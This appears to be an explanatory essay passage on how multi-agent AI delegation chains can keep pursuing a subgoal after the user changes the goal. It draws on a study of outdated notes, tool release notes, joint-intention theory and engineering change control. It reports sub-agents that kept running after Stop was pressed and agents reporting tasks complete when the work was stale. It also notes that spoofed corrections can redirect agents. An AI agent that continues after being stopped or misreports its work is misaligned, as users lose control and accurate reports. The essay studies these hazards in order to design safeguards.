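Like a derived requirement, a brief such as "Find a supplier for a 6 kg battery" gives a number without the reason for it. Lan and colleagues require the parent agent to explain why a subtask matters, what it has established and what is still uncertain. They want to prevent aimless searching, but the explanation would also be useful after a change. A buying agent that has been told the battery is for clinics 30 km away could question the order if it came across the new distance in a project file.

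### Where the change can go missing

The main agent may not pass the change on to every agent that needs it. It might tell the battery agent about the 50 km but not the box agent, because the box agent's brief mentions only "the whole flight". Recording the distance in the project's standing instructions would not fully solve this, because Claude Code's built-in Explore and Plan agents don't load those instructions. The main agent has to repeat anything important in their briefs.

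Some child agents can't receive a message until they have finished. If the battery agent is still working from its original brief, it may spend an hour comparing 6 kg batteries for a drone that now needs a larger one. Only that hour is lost if the main agent then discards the report, but the loss could be much larger if the battery agent can also place orders.

When a message does arrive, it adds the new goal to the child's context without deleting the old one. The battery agent might recalculate the mass correctly but keep the charger it chose for the smaller battery. The single-agent tests measured the same problem, but here the correction comes from another agent, which may have misunderstood it.

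The battery agent may have child agents of its own, such as a buying agent that is negotiating with suppliers. If the battery agent abandons the 6 kg design without telling the buying agent, the buying agent will still order 6 kg batteries, because its brief requires them.

Finally, the main agent may accept finished work without checking which goal it was for. The box agent might report that the insulation passed its cold test, but the test was for a 30 km flight. Lan and colleagues warn that errors spread when a parent agent trusts reports without checking them, and they require child agents to cite their sources. A citation lets the parent check that the test happened, but not that it was long enough for the new distance.

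The main agent might catch outdated work when a report comes back, because it can compare the report with the new distance. It can't rely on this check for the buying agent's order, because the order could go out before any report reaches the main agent.

### An experiment with outdated conclusions

In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) measured what happens when a child agent inherits a conclusion that its parent agent has since replaced. In one task, the child has to say which category cost the most from a list of purchases, with groceries at $40 and $30, and dining at $50, $25 and $40. The parent first concluded that groceries cost the most, which was true until the later dining entries arrived. The child can always add up the figures because it sees the full list, so missing information can't explain a wrong answer. The other task involves counting.

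They compared three ways of handing over the work:

- With a fresh start, the child receives only the purchases.
- With a curated handover, it also receives the correct conclusion, that dining leads.
- With a full copy, it receives all of this plus between 1 and 32 copies of the outdated conclusion, that groceries lead.

Hu and Ramachandran measured a model's ability by its accuracy with a fresh start. The net effect of a full copy is the child's accuracy with that copy minus its fresh-start accuracy, so a negative figure means the child would have done better without any of the parent's notes. They also counted how often the child chose the outdated answer.

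The four main models belong to the Qwen3 family and have 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Only the main test included a 14-billion-parameter model. Each model answered 4,800 multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 25%. The curated and full-copy scores in the table are the fresh-start scores plus the reported differences.

| Parameters | Fresh start | Curated handover | Full copy with 32 outdated notes | Net effect of the full copy | Chose the outdated answer |
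|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | 82% | 53% | 0 points | 45% |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | 97% | 47% | −19 points | 51% |
| 4 billion | 82% | 100% | 97% | +15 points | 3% |
| 8 billion | 85% | 100% | 98% | +13 points | 2% |
| 14 billion | 80% | 100% | 100% | +20 points | 0% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model did 19 points worse than with a fresh start (95% confidence interval: 12 to 25), even though its context contained the correct note. The smallest model broke even, but only because the correct note raised its score by about 30 points and the outdated notes lowered it by the same amount. The larger models rarely chose the outdated answer. Hu and Ramachandran call the vulnerable middle range of model sizes a "danger band".

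With four copies of the outdated notes, the 1.7-billion-parameter model still scored 6 points higher than with a fresh start. Its loss became statistically significant only at 32 copies, which is a lot. The model scored higher when neutral filler of the same length replaced the outdated notes, so the length of the text did not cause the loss.

Fewer copies did harm in a more realistic version, where the parent, which was the same model as the child, wrote its own notes from part of the data and corrected them after seeing the rest. A single outdated note lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 17 points, and 32 copies lowered it by 43. However, that model had reached the outdated conclusion and then corrected it in only 30 of the 60 cases, and in those the loss with 32 copies was 26 points. Brief notes that didn't restate the totals caused no net harm. An old table of battery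 calculations is therefore probably more dangerous to pass on than a passing mention of 30 km.

### When the old note stands alone

The larger models did well only because they also had the correct note. In a further test, Hu and Ramachandran removed that note and left only the purchases and 32 copies of the outdated conclusion.

| Parameters | Accuracy with a fresh start | Accuracy with only outdated notes | Chose the outdated answer |
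|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 55% | 22% | 69% |
| 1.7 billion | 64% | 1% | 97% |
| 4 billion | 85% | 10% | 90% |
| 8 billion | 84% | 6% | 94% |

All four models mostly followed the old note, although they could have found the right answer by adding a few numbers. In the main test, the larger models had apparently compared the two notes rather than redone the sum. This result is more worrying for delegation than the danger band, because a child agent that starts before a correction has only the old conclusion. A fork that inherited "the battery weighs 6 kg" might keep using that figure even if the list of clinics in its files had changed.

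### How far the results apply

The danger band may be specific to these models and tasks. On the counting task, outdated notes harmed the two smaller of three Llama models but not the one with 8 billion parameters. That suggests models become robust above a certain size, rather than being vulnerable only in the middle of the range. Even so, the 8-billion Llama model lost 14 points on a harder version of the addition task. The 1.7-billion Qwen3 model lost 38 points on addition but none on counting at normal difficulty. On MuSiQue and HotpotQA, two published sets of questions that require combining facts from several texts, no model did significantly worse than with a fresh start.

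The order of the notes also matters. In the main test, the outdated notes came last. On a subset of 40 problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 15 points with this order but gained 14 when the outdated notes came first. Hu and Ramachandran argue that the outdated notes belong last because a child agent inherits its parent agent's latest working notes. But those notes would be outdated only if the parent had failed to update them. When a user changes a goal, the correction normally comes after the old goal, so a plain copy of the conversation may do less harm than the main result suggests. The danger is greater if the parent keeps adding summaries that repeat the old battery mass.

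Compared with a full copy containing 32 outdated notes, curated handover raised average accuracy on every dataset, by 21 points on the main tasks, 10 on MuSiQue and 7 on HotpotQA. The gain on the main tasks was 50 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 2 or 3 for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Having the 1.7-billion-parameter model reason before answering didn't remove the harm from outdated notes. The gains from curated handover are an upper limit, because the researchers had already identified the outdated conclusion and left it out, whereas a real parent agent would have to recognize it first.

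All of these are small open models, far less capable than the ones behind leading coding agents. Larger models may well do better when they have both notes. There is less reason to expect them to disregard an old note on its own, since the 8-billion-parameter model followed it more often than the 0.6-billion-parameter model did.

The experiment also tested outdated conclusions, not outdated goals. A child agent can disprove "groceries lead" by adding up the purchases, but it can't learn from battery data that the health service now wants to reach clinics 50 km away. A child that nobody tells about a new goal is therefore less able to discover the error than any child in the experiment. If someone does tell it, a clear instruction to replace 30 km with 50 km may be easier to follow than two contradictory notes.

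### Redirecting and stopping a child

Current tools can at least get a message to a sub-agent that is still working. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, as of June 2026, a user can ask Codex to steer or stop a running sub-agent. By default, a sub-agent in Codex can't start sub-agents of its own. Users can change this, but OpenAI warns that deeper delegation can multiply agents, which raises costs and makes the work less predictable. Under the default, the drone's main agent would have to start the buying agent itself, which removes one handover.

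Claude Code allows up to five levels of sub-agents, a limit Anthropic set "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". Sub-agents normally run in the background while the main conversation continues. An agent can message a sub-agent it launched while that sub-agent is running, and the sub-agent treats a correction from it as part of the task.

Release notes from Anthropic (2026) describe a change on November 3 that makes such messages arrive earlier. If the child is running a command, Claude Code moves the command to the background without stopping it, so the child can read the message. The buying agent would learn sooner that the battery is wrong, but a script already sending the order would keep running.

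The rule about corrections covers the agent that launched the child, so the battery agent is the natural one to tell the buying agent. Losses compound here as they do in impact analysis over several levels. If each agent independently passes on 95% of corrections, about 77% will get through five handovers. A user can also open a child's transcript and write to the child directly, but would still have to tell the main agent separately.

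If a user stops a Claude Code sub-agent, the main agent can't restart it by sending a message until the user resumes it. If the main agent stopped the sub-agent, the main agent's next message restarts it. In both cases the sub-agent keeps its full history, including the old distance.

It is less clear what happens to the agents below a stopped child. OpenAI's guide doesn't cover this, and Anthropic's instructions for stopping a sub-agent mention only that sub-agent. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes companies' release notes, lists a fix in a mid-November version that makes pressing Stop on a phone or the web end background sub-agents along with the main agent's current turn. Before the fix, a session could look idle on the phone while its sub-agents were still running. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found that stopping a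 task by its identifier was unreliable in the command-line agents they tested. They list an identifier that also covers a task's descendants as a feature still needed.

A job may also move outside the tool. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and services, lets a server run a request as a longer task. Claude Code added support for these tasks on November 6. According to Anthropic's release note, the agent receives the result when the task finishes, but the note doesn't describe how a user would withdraw the task. If the buying agent has passed the battery order to a supplier's server, stopping the agent might not stop the order.

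### Reports from actual use

There seems to be no detailed public account of a working chain of agents that kept pursuing a goal after its user had changed it. The closest evidence comes from bug reports and fixes. The mid-November version of Claude Code fixed a bug that could stop a session's new goal from taking effect if the user entered it while background work and certain end-of-turn scripts were running. It also fixed a bug where remote sessions could run a reply again after a restart, even though the user had pressed Stop.

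A post on Cursor's user forum, *Subagents and nested subagents disappear from chat pane but still running*, describes agents that vanished from view while files kept changing. The user had not changed the instructions, but would have had trouble correcting agents that were no longer on screen.

Hu and Ramachandran also cite research by Cai, Zhang and Hei, who identified a hazard in several agent frameworks where a correction fails to reach a child agent that is already working. That research mainly concerns attackers who might exploit the weakness, so it doesn't show how often ordinary changes of mind get lost. The lack of public cases doesn't show that such losses are rare, either. A buying agent that orders the 6 kg batteries will report that it completed its task, and the health service may not discover the mistake until the batteries arrive.

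## Methods for keeping delegated subgoals current

The buying agent made its mistake because the reason for ordering 6 kg batteries no longer applied, and nothing connected the order to that reason. Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models could delegate work. Some worked out what obligations team members have to each other when a shared goal ends, and others built programs that withdraw a conclusion when the reasons for it no longer hold.

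### Commitments that end with their reasons

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed the theory of joint intentions around 1990 to explain how a team differs from several people who happen to act at the same time. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives the example of two drivers in a convoy, where one leads until the other knows the way home. If each driver merely intends to do their part for as long as the other does, a leader who realizes they don't know the way could speed off. The convoy can also break up needlessly if the follower mistakes an ordinary turn for a sign that the leader has given up.

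The theory begins with a single agent. An agent committed to a goal p for a reason q believes that p isn't true yet and wants it to become true. It goes on wanting this until it believes one of three things:

```
p is now true
p can never become true
q is false
```

The reason for a commitment can be a higher goal, so commitments can form a chain. The buying agent wants to order a 6 kg battery because the drone needs one, and the drone needs one because it must fly 72 km. Once the agent believes the drone must fly 120 km instead, it can drop the order.

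When two agents commit jointly to a goal, an agent that discovers the goal is achieved or impossible must let the other know. The commitment ends only when they mutually believe it, meaning that both believe it, each believes that the other does, and so on. Until then the other agent carries on, even if it suspects that something is wrong. Levesque and colleagues defend this persistence by arguing that each member can count on hearing from the others if the work becomes futile, and that a team whose members quit at the first doubt would break up. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, describe the tradeoff as accepting some overhead in return for protection against failures and misunderstandings.

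A changed goal can make a subgoal pointless without making it complete or impossible. After the switch to 50 km, for example, an agent can still order a 6 kg battery, but there is no longer a reason to. The 1990 definition lets a team drop a goal once its members mutually believe that the reason for it has gone, but it requires a member to tell the others only when a goal is achieved or impossible. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* also applies this duty to goals that have become irrelevant. A delegation chain needs this broader version, under which the main agent would have to tell the battery agent about the change to 50 km, and the battery agent would have to tell the buying agent.

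Levesque and colleagues also assume that agents can always deliver the news. Without that assumption, persistence is risky, because a buying agent that relies on others to warn it will keep ordering the wrong batteries if the warning doesn't arrive.

A delegation chain may not need mutual belief. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) shows by example that agents can act jointly without it, and proposes a weaker condition on what agents believe when they act. That condition is a more practical aim for the drone project. The buying agent has to know about the 50 km figure before it places the order, but the box agent doesn't have to find out at the same moment.

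### Helicopter pilots that tell each other

Tambe applied the theory to simulated helicopter pilots used in military training. At first, his pilots followed coordination plans written for particular situations. In demonstrations in 1995 and 1996, one commander ended a battle early and flew home without telling the rest of the company, which stayed at the battle position. Some pilots missed instructions that the commander sent while they were busy. Another company waited indefinitely for a report from a scout that had crashed into a hillside. Tambe tried adding a special plan for each failure, but new failures kept appearing as the simulations grew.

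He then gave the pilots a general model of teamwork called STEAM, which represents the team's goals separately from each pilot's own. When a pilot learns that a team goal has ended, it normally has to tell the team before dropping the goal. The message also includes what the others need for their next task. For example, a pilot that sees tanks on the route tells the others to abandon the flight plan and gives the tanks' position so they can avoid them. Likewise, a notice to the battery agent should cancel the old range and give the new one.

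STEAM detects that a goal has ended only from conditions specified in advance. A language model can detect changes that nobody listed, but it can also mistake an ordinary remark for a change.

### Conclusions that fall with their justifications

Truth maintenance determines what an agent should stop believing after a change, not whom it should tell. In 1979, the computer scientist Doyle built a system that records the reasons for each conclusion and uses them to trace the consequences of a change. He later preferred the term "reason maintenance" and pointed out that the method works for many kinds of mental structures, so it can cover goals as well as beliefs.

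For the drone, the records would look like this:

```
clinics 30 km away + 20% reserve   -->  range 72 km
range 72 km + 15 Wh per km         -->  battery energy 1,080 Wh
1,080 Wh + 180 Wh per kg           -->  battery mass 6 kg
```

If the health service withdraws the 30 km figure, all three conclusions are withdrawn too. A conclusion with a second justification would be kept, which is correct only if that justification is sufficient by itself. D6, the cold-box requirement, might wrongly be kept because of a rule on blood storage.

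A conclusion withdrawn after a change may still be true, just as a suspect flag may be a false alarm. For example, the launch rail may still be strong enough after the take-off mass changes. An agent therefore has to work the conclusion out again rather than assume it is false. StateForge, the goal tracker that Zhang and colleagues tested on single agents, removes conclusions in a similar way but did no better than a plain recap.

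On a rival view, an agent should keep as many of its beliefs as it can without contradicting what it has just learned, regardless of where those beliefs came from. This avoids recording reasons, but it suits delegation badly because a child agent often receives only the result of a calculation. Without the calculation itself, the agent can't tell whether "the clinics are 50 km away" contradicts "order a 6 kg battery".

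### How often to reconsider

An agent that constantly rechecks its goals gets little done, but without any rechecking it may finish work that is no longer wanted. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching targets that appear and disappear. A "bold" agent finished its current plan before making another, and a "cautious" agent reconsidered at every opportunity.

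When the grid changed slowly, the bold agent did better because it spent less time planning. When the grid changed quickly, the cautious agent did better, provided that planning didn't take too long, because it gave up on targets that had vanished and noticed new ones. Bold agents also improved when they reconsidered their plans after particular events, such as their target disappearing. Later researchers replicated and extended the experiments and again found that the value of sticking to a plan depended on the environment.

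The agent in Tileworld worked alone, could see the grid for itself and always had the same overall aim, so the experiment doesn't show which interval the drone's agents should use. But it does suggest separating the check from the reconsideration. Comparing two version numbers takes almost no computation, so an agent can do it often and rethink the plan only when the number has changed. Reconsidering after this kind of event helped the bold agents.

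### Knowing what the commander wanted

Telling a child agent the reason for its task is useful only if the child can act on that reason. Armies relied on this idea long before programmers did. A US Army order includes a statement of the commander's intent, which gives the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants, so that subordinates can adapt when the plan no longer applies. By 1993, officers two levels below the commander were expected under Army doctrine to understand that intent.

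A study published in 2000 tested how company commanders in four active-duty battalions responded to unexpected events when they had a statement of their battalion commander's intent. Each battalion commander wrote an order that included the statement, and four company commanders in each battalion made their own plans from the order. The company commanders then received two reports of unexpected events. In one, the company couldn't complete its mission but could still help achieve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished its mission easily and had to decide what to do next. In both cases, the statement of intent contained enough information to guide a decision.

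This produced 32 decisions. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of them (53%) matched what they had wanted. Three of the 17 matched only by coincidence, because the company commander had misread the situation. Another three differed substantially from the battalion commander's own answer, although he had accepted them as being along the right lines. Without these six, 11 of the 32 decisions (34%) matched.

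Officers who had served under their commander for longer, up to 21 months, did not clearly do better. The successful ones referred to the statement of intent, and the unsuccessful ones generally didn't. But the study can't show how much the statements helped, because better officers may simply read their orders more carefully and no group worked without a statement.

The commander's aim stayed the same throughout, so the study is closest to a case where a child agent knows the true goal and has to adapt its task. A language model may do better or worse than these officers, but it would be unwise to assume that a one-sentence explanation is enough. The three generous judgments also suggest that parent agents may approve a child's work because it sounds right.

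### Reasons and version numbers in the brief

The buying agent's brief could include both the reason for the order and the version of the need behind it:

```
task:      order a 6 kg battery
reason:    the drone must fly 72 km, to clinics 30 km away and back
based on:  N1, version 1
check:     before placing the order
```

Before ordering, the agent looks up N1, the health service's own need, finds version 2 and stops. The brief has to cite N1's version number because, if it cited only the battery mass D2, the agent would find nothing new until someone had updated D2.

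The reason and the version number serve different purposes. If a new version only corrects a spelling mistake, the reason shows the agent that it can continue. The reason can also help when circumstances change but nobody edits N1. The box agent's brief could serve neither purpose if its only stated reason was a rule on blood storage and it didn't cite N1.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) worry about agents that carry out any instruction that doesn't break a rule. In a long chain, each agent then acts as "an unthinking router" and passes small misunderstandings along. They want agents to question requests that look permissible but are unclear in context. For example, an order for batteries breaks no rule, so an agent would need to know why they were ordered to see any reason to question it. Questions cause delay, since somebody higher up has to answer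 them.

The framework covers many other parts of delegation, from choosing an agent to cancelling its work. It is a proposal, so it can suggest designs but can't show how well they work.

One of its proposals concerns chains in which the top agent can't observe the bottom one. The middle agent checks the work below it and sends a signed report upward. The top agent then has to trust the middle agent's checking, perhaps because an outside body has certified it. A signed report that the batteries passed inspection would still mislead if they were 6 kg batteries, so these reports should also include the version of the goal.

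### Notices sent down and checks made upward

Suppose the buying agent hands the order to a supplier's agent, so that there are four levels of agents below the health service. Each agent checks the level above it every 10 minutes. In the worst case, the health service changes N1 just after the main agent has looked, and the same bad timing repeats at every level:

```
10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40 minutes
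```

If the agents check at unrelated times, the average delay is about 20 minutes plus the time each agent takes to revise its own instructions. A supplier's agent could easily place an order in that time.

Accuracy also falls with each level. If each agent passes on the change correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the fourth level receives it correctly is 0.95⁴, or 81%. The table compares four arrangements on these assumptions.

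| Arrangement | Longest delay at the fourth level | Chance that the fourth level gets it right |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent checks the one above | 40 minutes | 81% |
| Every agent checks N1 itself | 10 minutes | 95% |
| Each agent passes a notice down at once | Almost none | 81% |
| The health service's system notifies every agent | Almost none | 95% |

The chance that all four agents get the change right is 81% in every row, because four messages or readings have to succeed. With direct notices, though, each failure affects only one agent, while a failure at the first relay leaves all four working with the old distance.

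Receipts help with lost messages. If a sender retries once when it gets no receipt, a relay that loses 5% of messages will lose only 0.25%, and 99% will get through all four levels. Similarly, when a team starts an activity together in STEAM, the leader repeats its message until every member has confirmed. A receipt doesn't catch a misunderstanding, so it is better for the agent to reply with its new figure. For example, a battery agent that answers "5 kg" has probably misread 50 km as the length of the round trip.

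Direct notices require a list of every agent in the chain, which may be hard to keep. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent may not want to reveal its suppliers to its client. They also warn that a central coordinator can become a bottleneck and that the whole network depends on it. As with suspect flags, a sensible combination is to tell everyone immediately to hold any order that depends on N1, then send the new figures down level by level.

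Notifying everyone also interrupts agents that the change doesn't affect. Tambe gives a rule for deciding whether to send a message when it is uncertain that the news matters:

```
send if:
chance it matters × chance they haven't heard × cost of not knowing
    >  cost of message + chance it doesn't matter × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose the main agent estimates a 10% chance that the new distance affects the cold box and a 90% chance that the box agent doesn't know about it. Rebuilding the box would take 40 hours, a needless review would take one hour, and sending the message takes no time. The left side is 3.6 hours and the right side is 0.9, so the main agent should send the notice. If the chance that the distance matters were only 2%, the two sides would be 0.72 and 0.98, and the main agent should not send it. For such cases, Tambe adds a milder message that warns of a possible problem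 without telling anyone to stop.

The rule depends on estimates that are hard to make, and STEAM itself uses only "low", "medium" and "high". The rule would not have helped with D6 if the main agent had never considered that distance could matter to a cold box. When messages are easy to send and mistakes could do serious harm, it is safer to notify everyone.

Upward checks are a useful backup because they work even if the sender forgets to notify an agent. Four agents checking every 10 minutes make 576 checks a day for a need that may change once a month, but comparing version numbers takes very little computing. Checks are most valuable just before a step that is hard to undo, such as placing an order, but N1 could still change between the check and the order. The purchasing system can prevent this problem by comparing version numbers itself and rejecting any order based on an old version.

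### Subgoals that expire

A parent agent can also give each subgoal a time limit, after which the child must stop unless the parent renews it. Levesque and colleagues mention in a footnote that the reason for a joint commitment can include an expiry date, after which the commitment ends regardless of the goal's status.

With a one-hour limit, a buying agent that misses every notice still stops within an hour. The limit also stops child agents whose parent has crashed or whose user has closed the session, which no notice from the parent could do.

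Time limits can add up in the same way as the checks. If each of the four agents renews its child's task for a full hour just before its own time runs out, the last task could continue for four hours after the health service stops renewing. To prevent this, no child's limit should be later than its parent's. If the main agent has permission until noon, every task below it should end by noon.

The drawback is that good work stops when a parent is slow to renew, so designers will be tempted to make renewal automatic. Renewing a task without checking the current goal offers no more protection than clearing suspect flags in bulk, so the parent should have to compare versions each time it renews. An expired task also needs a safe place to stop, because a test drone 20 km from home can't simply stop working when its task expires at noon.

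### Who may change a goal

A child agent that receives a correction has to decide whether to believe it, because if it accepts every correction, anyone can redirect it. The message "the drone must now reach 50 km" could come from the health service, a confused agent elsewhere in the project, or a web page the child read.

Engineers use a change control board to reserve certain decisions for certain people. The drone's agents could use simpler rules. Only the health service may change N1, while the battery agent may change the battery mass as long as the drone still meets N1. An agent that learns something relevant but has no authority to change the goal can still ask for a pause. Pausing an order for ten minutes usually does little harm, so many more agents can be allowed to pause work than to change the goal.

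These rules can also cause a stale subgoal. If the only person who can change N1 is on holiday, the agents may all know that the clinics are farther away and still have to work to 30 km. Having a deputy solves most of this problem. STEAM instead has members follow their leader's choice even when they disagree, and Tambe leaves negotiation to other research. This keeps the team together, but a leader with outdated information then misleads the whole team.

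Permissions can limit the damage from any of these failures. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should pass on only the access a subtask requires, and that a system should cancel access all the way down the chain when an agent behaves suspiciously. The same mechanism could work for a changed goal. If the buying agent's permission to spend money depends on version 1 of N1, that permission ends when the health service issues version 2, even if nobody notifies the agent.

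### Stopping work that is half finished

When an agent's work has already had effects elsewhere, dealing with those effects is harder than telling the agent to stop. Tomašev and colleagues base the response to a failure on whether the work can be undone. The system may automatically reassign a failed subtask to another agent if the subtask is reversible, but it must stop immediately or refer the matter to a person if the subtask is irreversible and highly critical.

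This is a good starting point, but stopping immediately isn't always safest. An agent halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both unusable if it stops, so designers should identify safe stopping points in advance. The table shows how this might work when N1 changes to 50 km.

| Work in progress | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Comparing 6 kg batteries | Stop, but keep the notes on suppliers |
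| An order that the supplier hasn't accepted | Withdraw it |
| An order that the supplier has shipped | Ask the health service whether any drones can use it |
| A cold test with 20 minutes left | Finish it if the result will help in designing the thicker insulation |
| A test flight | Land first |

To respond in this way, the agents need a record of every outside action and how to reverse it. Otherwise the buying agent might cancel the battery but forget the matching charger. Cancelling can also cost money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest addressing this when an agent accepts a task, with a contract that sets compensation for cancellation and allows renegotiation after unforeseen events. A supplier that knows it will recover its costs has less reason to resist a change.

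### When the goal keeps changing

Methods that respond quickly to every change can make a project unstable. Suppose the health service switches its requirement between 30 km and 50 km every two hours, and the agents need an hour and a half to revise the design each time. They would have only half an hour between changes for other work.

Tomašev and colleagues consider a similar danger in their proposed markets, where agents bid for tasks. A task might pass repeatedly between barely qualified agents, or one failure might trigger many reassignments. They suggest waiting periods before agents can bid for a task again, smaller adjustments to an agent's reputation after each result, and fees that rise when someone reassigns work often. They also want decisions to reassign work to account for the overhead of switching.

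These remedies are meant for tasks that move between agents too often, not for a principal who can't decide. A waiting period could still help the drone project if it applied only to redesign. The agents would hold the battery order as soon as N1 changed, but start recalculating only after the new distance had stood for, say, an hour. If the waiting period also applied to the hold, the buying agent would have an extra hour to order the wrong battery. Rising fees have a similar drawback because they discourage necessary changes along with pointless ones.

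### Would engineering practice keep a chain current?

Most of these designs adapt something that engineers already do, such as recording a rationale, flagging links or holding a board meeting. It is tempting to conclude that a delegation chain would stay current if agents followed good engineering practice. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Someone recognizes the change as a change.
2. Every subgoal has a link to its reason.
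3. The links reveal which subgoals the change affects.
4. Agents that receive a notice act on it.
5. Revising the work is better than finishing it.

All five have to hold for the same change. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time. In practice they wouldn't be independent, and one method can make up for another's failure. For example, an expiry date will stop an agent that ignored a notice.

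Changes are harder for agents to recognize than for engineers, because a board considers a change only after someone submits a request, while a user may just mention it in conversation. The health service might say that two clinics in the next valley have joined the scheme, and the main agent might treat this as background, although it raises the distance to 50 km. Users may also change their minds without saying anything, and agents in the Drift-Bench++ tests often failed after such shifts. The main agent can reduce the problem by restating the goals after any message that might affect them and asking the user to confirm the new version. This should work well for changes that the user mentions. It can't reliably catch unstated changes, and users tire of questions, so the agent should at least ask before taking steps that are hard to undo.

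The premise about links looks doubtful, because engineers have had traceability tools for decades and many companies still keep their requirements in word processors and spreadsheets. Agents have an advantage because software starts every child agent, and it can attach the parent's identity and the current version of N1 to each brief without relying on anyone's memory. The box agent would then have a link to N1, whereas no engineer gave D6 one. But the link would show only that the task belongs to a project based on N1, as every other task in the project does. Software can record who delegated what much more easily than why the task took the form it did.

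Automatic links of this kind lead to everything, so they don't help much in identifying what a change affects. More specific links would produce fewer false alarms but could miss the cold box again. Even a perfect set of links couldn't show that the launch rail can handle 27 kg but not 31.5 kg, because that depends on the numbers. But agents may not need selective links. A dozen agents can rework all of their subgoals from the new distance and compare them with the old ones, which would be far too much work for a team of engineers with thousands of requirements. Hu and Ramachandran's results suggest giving fresh agents a curated handover for this, so that they don't inherit the old conclusions.

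Reworking everything has limits too. A fresh box agent that knows the drone must fly 120 km might calculate the flight time and specify thicker insulation, or it might write "the whole flight" again. Two runs of a language model can also differ when nothing relevant has changed, so some differences between old and new subgoals would be false alarms. The method also can't help with a battery that a supplier has already built. This premise is probably the weakest of the five, because it depends on somebody realizing that distance matters to a cold box, which software can't enforce.

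Engineers may clear change notices in bulk without acting on them, and agents may acknowledge goals and then fail to achieve them. For agents, however, software can block the action. For example, a purchasing system can reject orders based on version 1 of N1 even if the buying agent never read the notice. An agent could still get a 6 kg order through by citing version 2 without redoing the calculation, so for expensive orders the system should also check the mass against the current range.

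The last premise is false as stated. Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents did well in a slowly changing world by finishing what they had started. A principal may also return to the old goal, as the health ministry did when it decided to supply the distant clinics by van. Suppose finishing the comparison of 6 kg batteries takes one more hour, while starting it again later would take five. Finishing it now is then worthwhile if the chance of needing it is more than 20%.

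To keep the chain current, it is enough that someone with the authority to decide compares revising a subgoal with finishing it when the goal changes. If the health service chooses to build its first ten drones for clinics 30 km away, the 6 kg order is no longer stale, because it has a new reason. The main agent should put that reason in the buying agent's brief, or the next version check will cancel an order that the health service wants.
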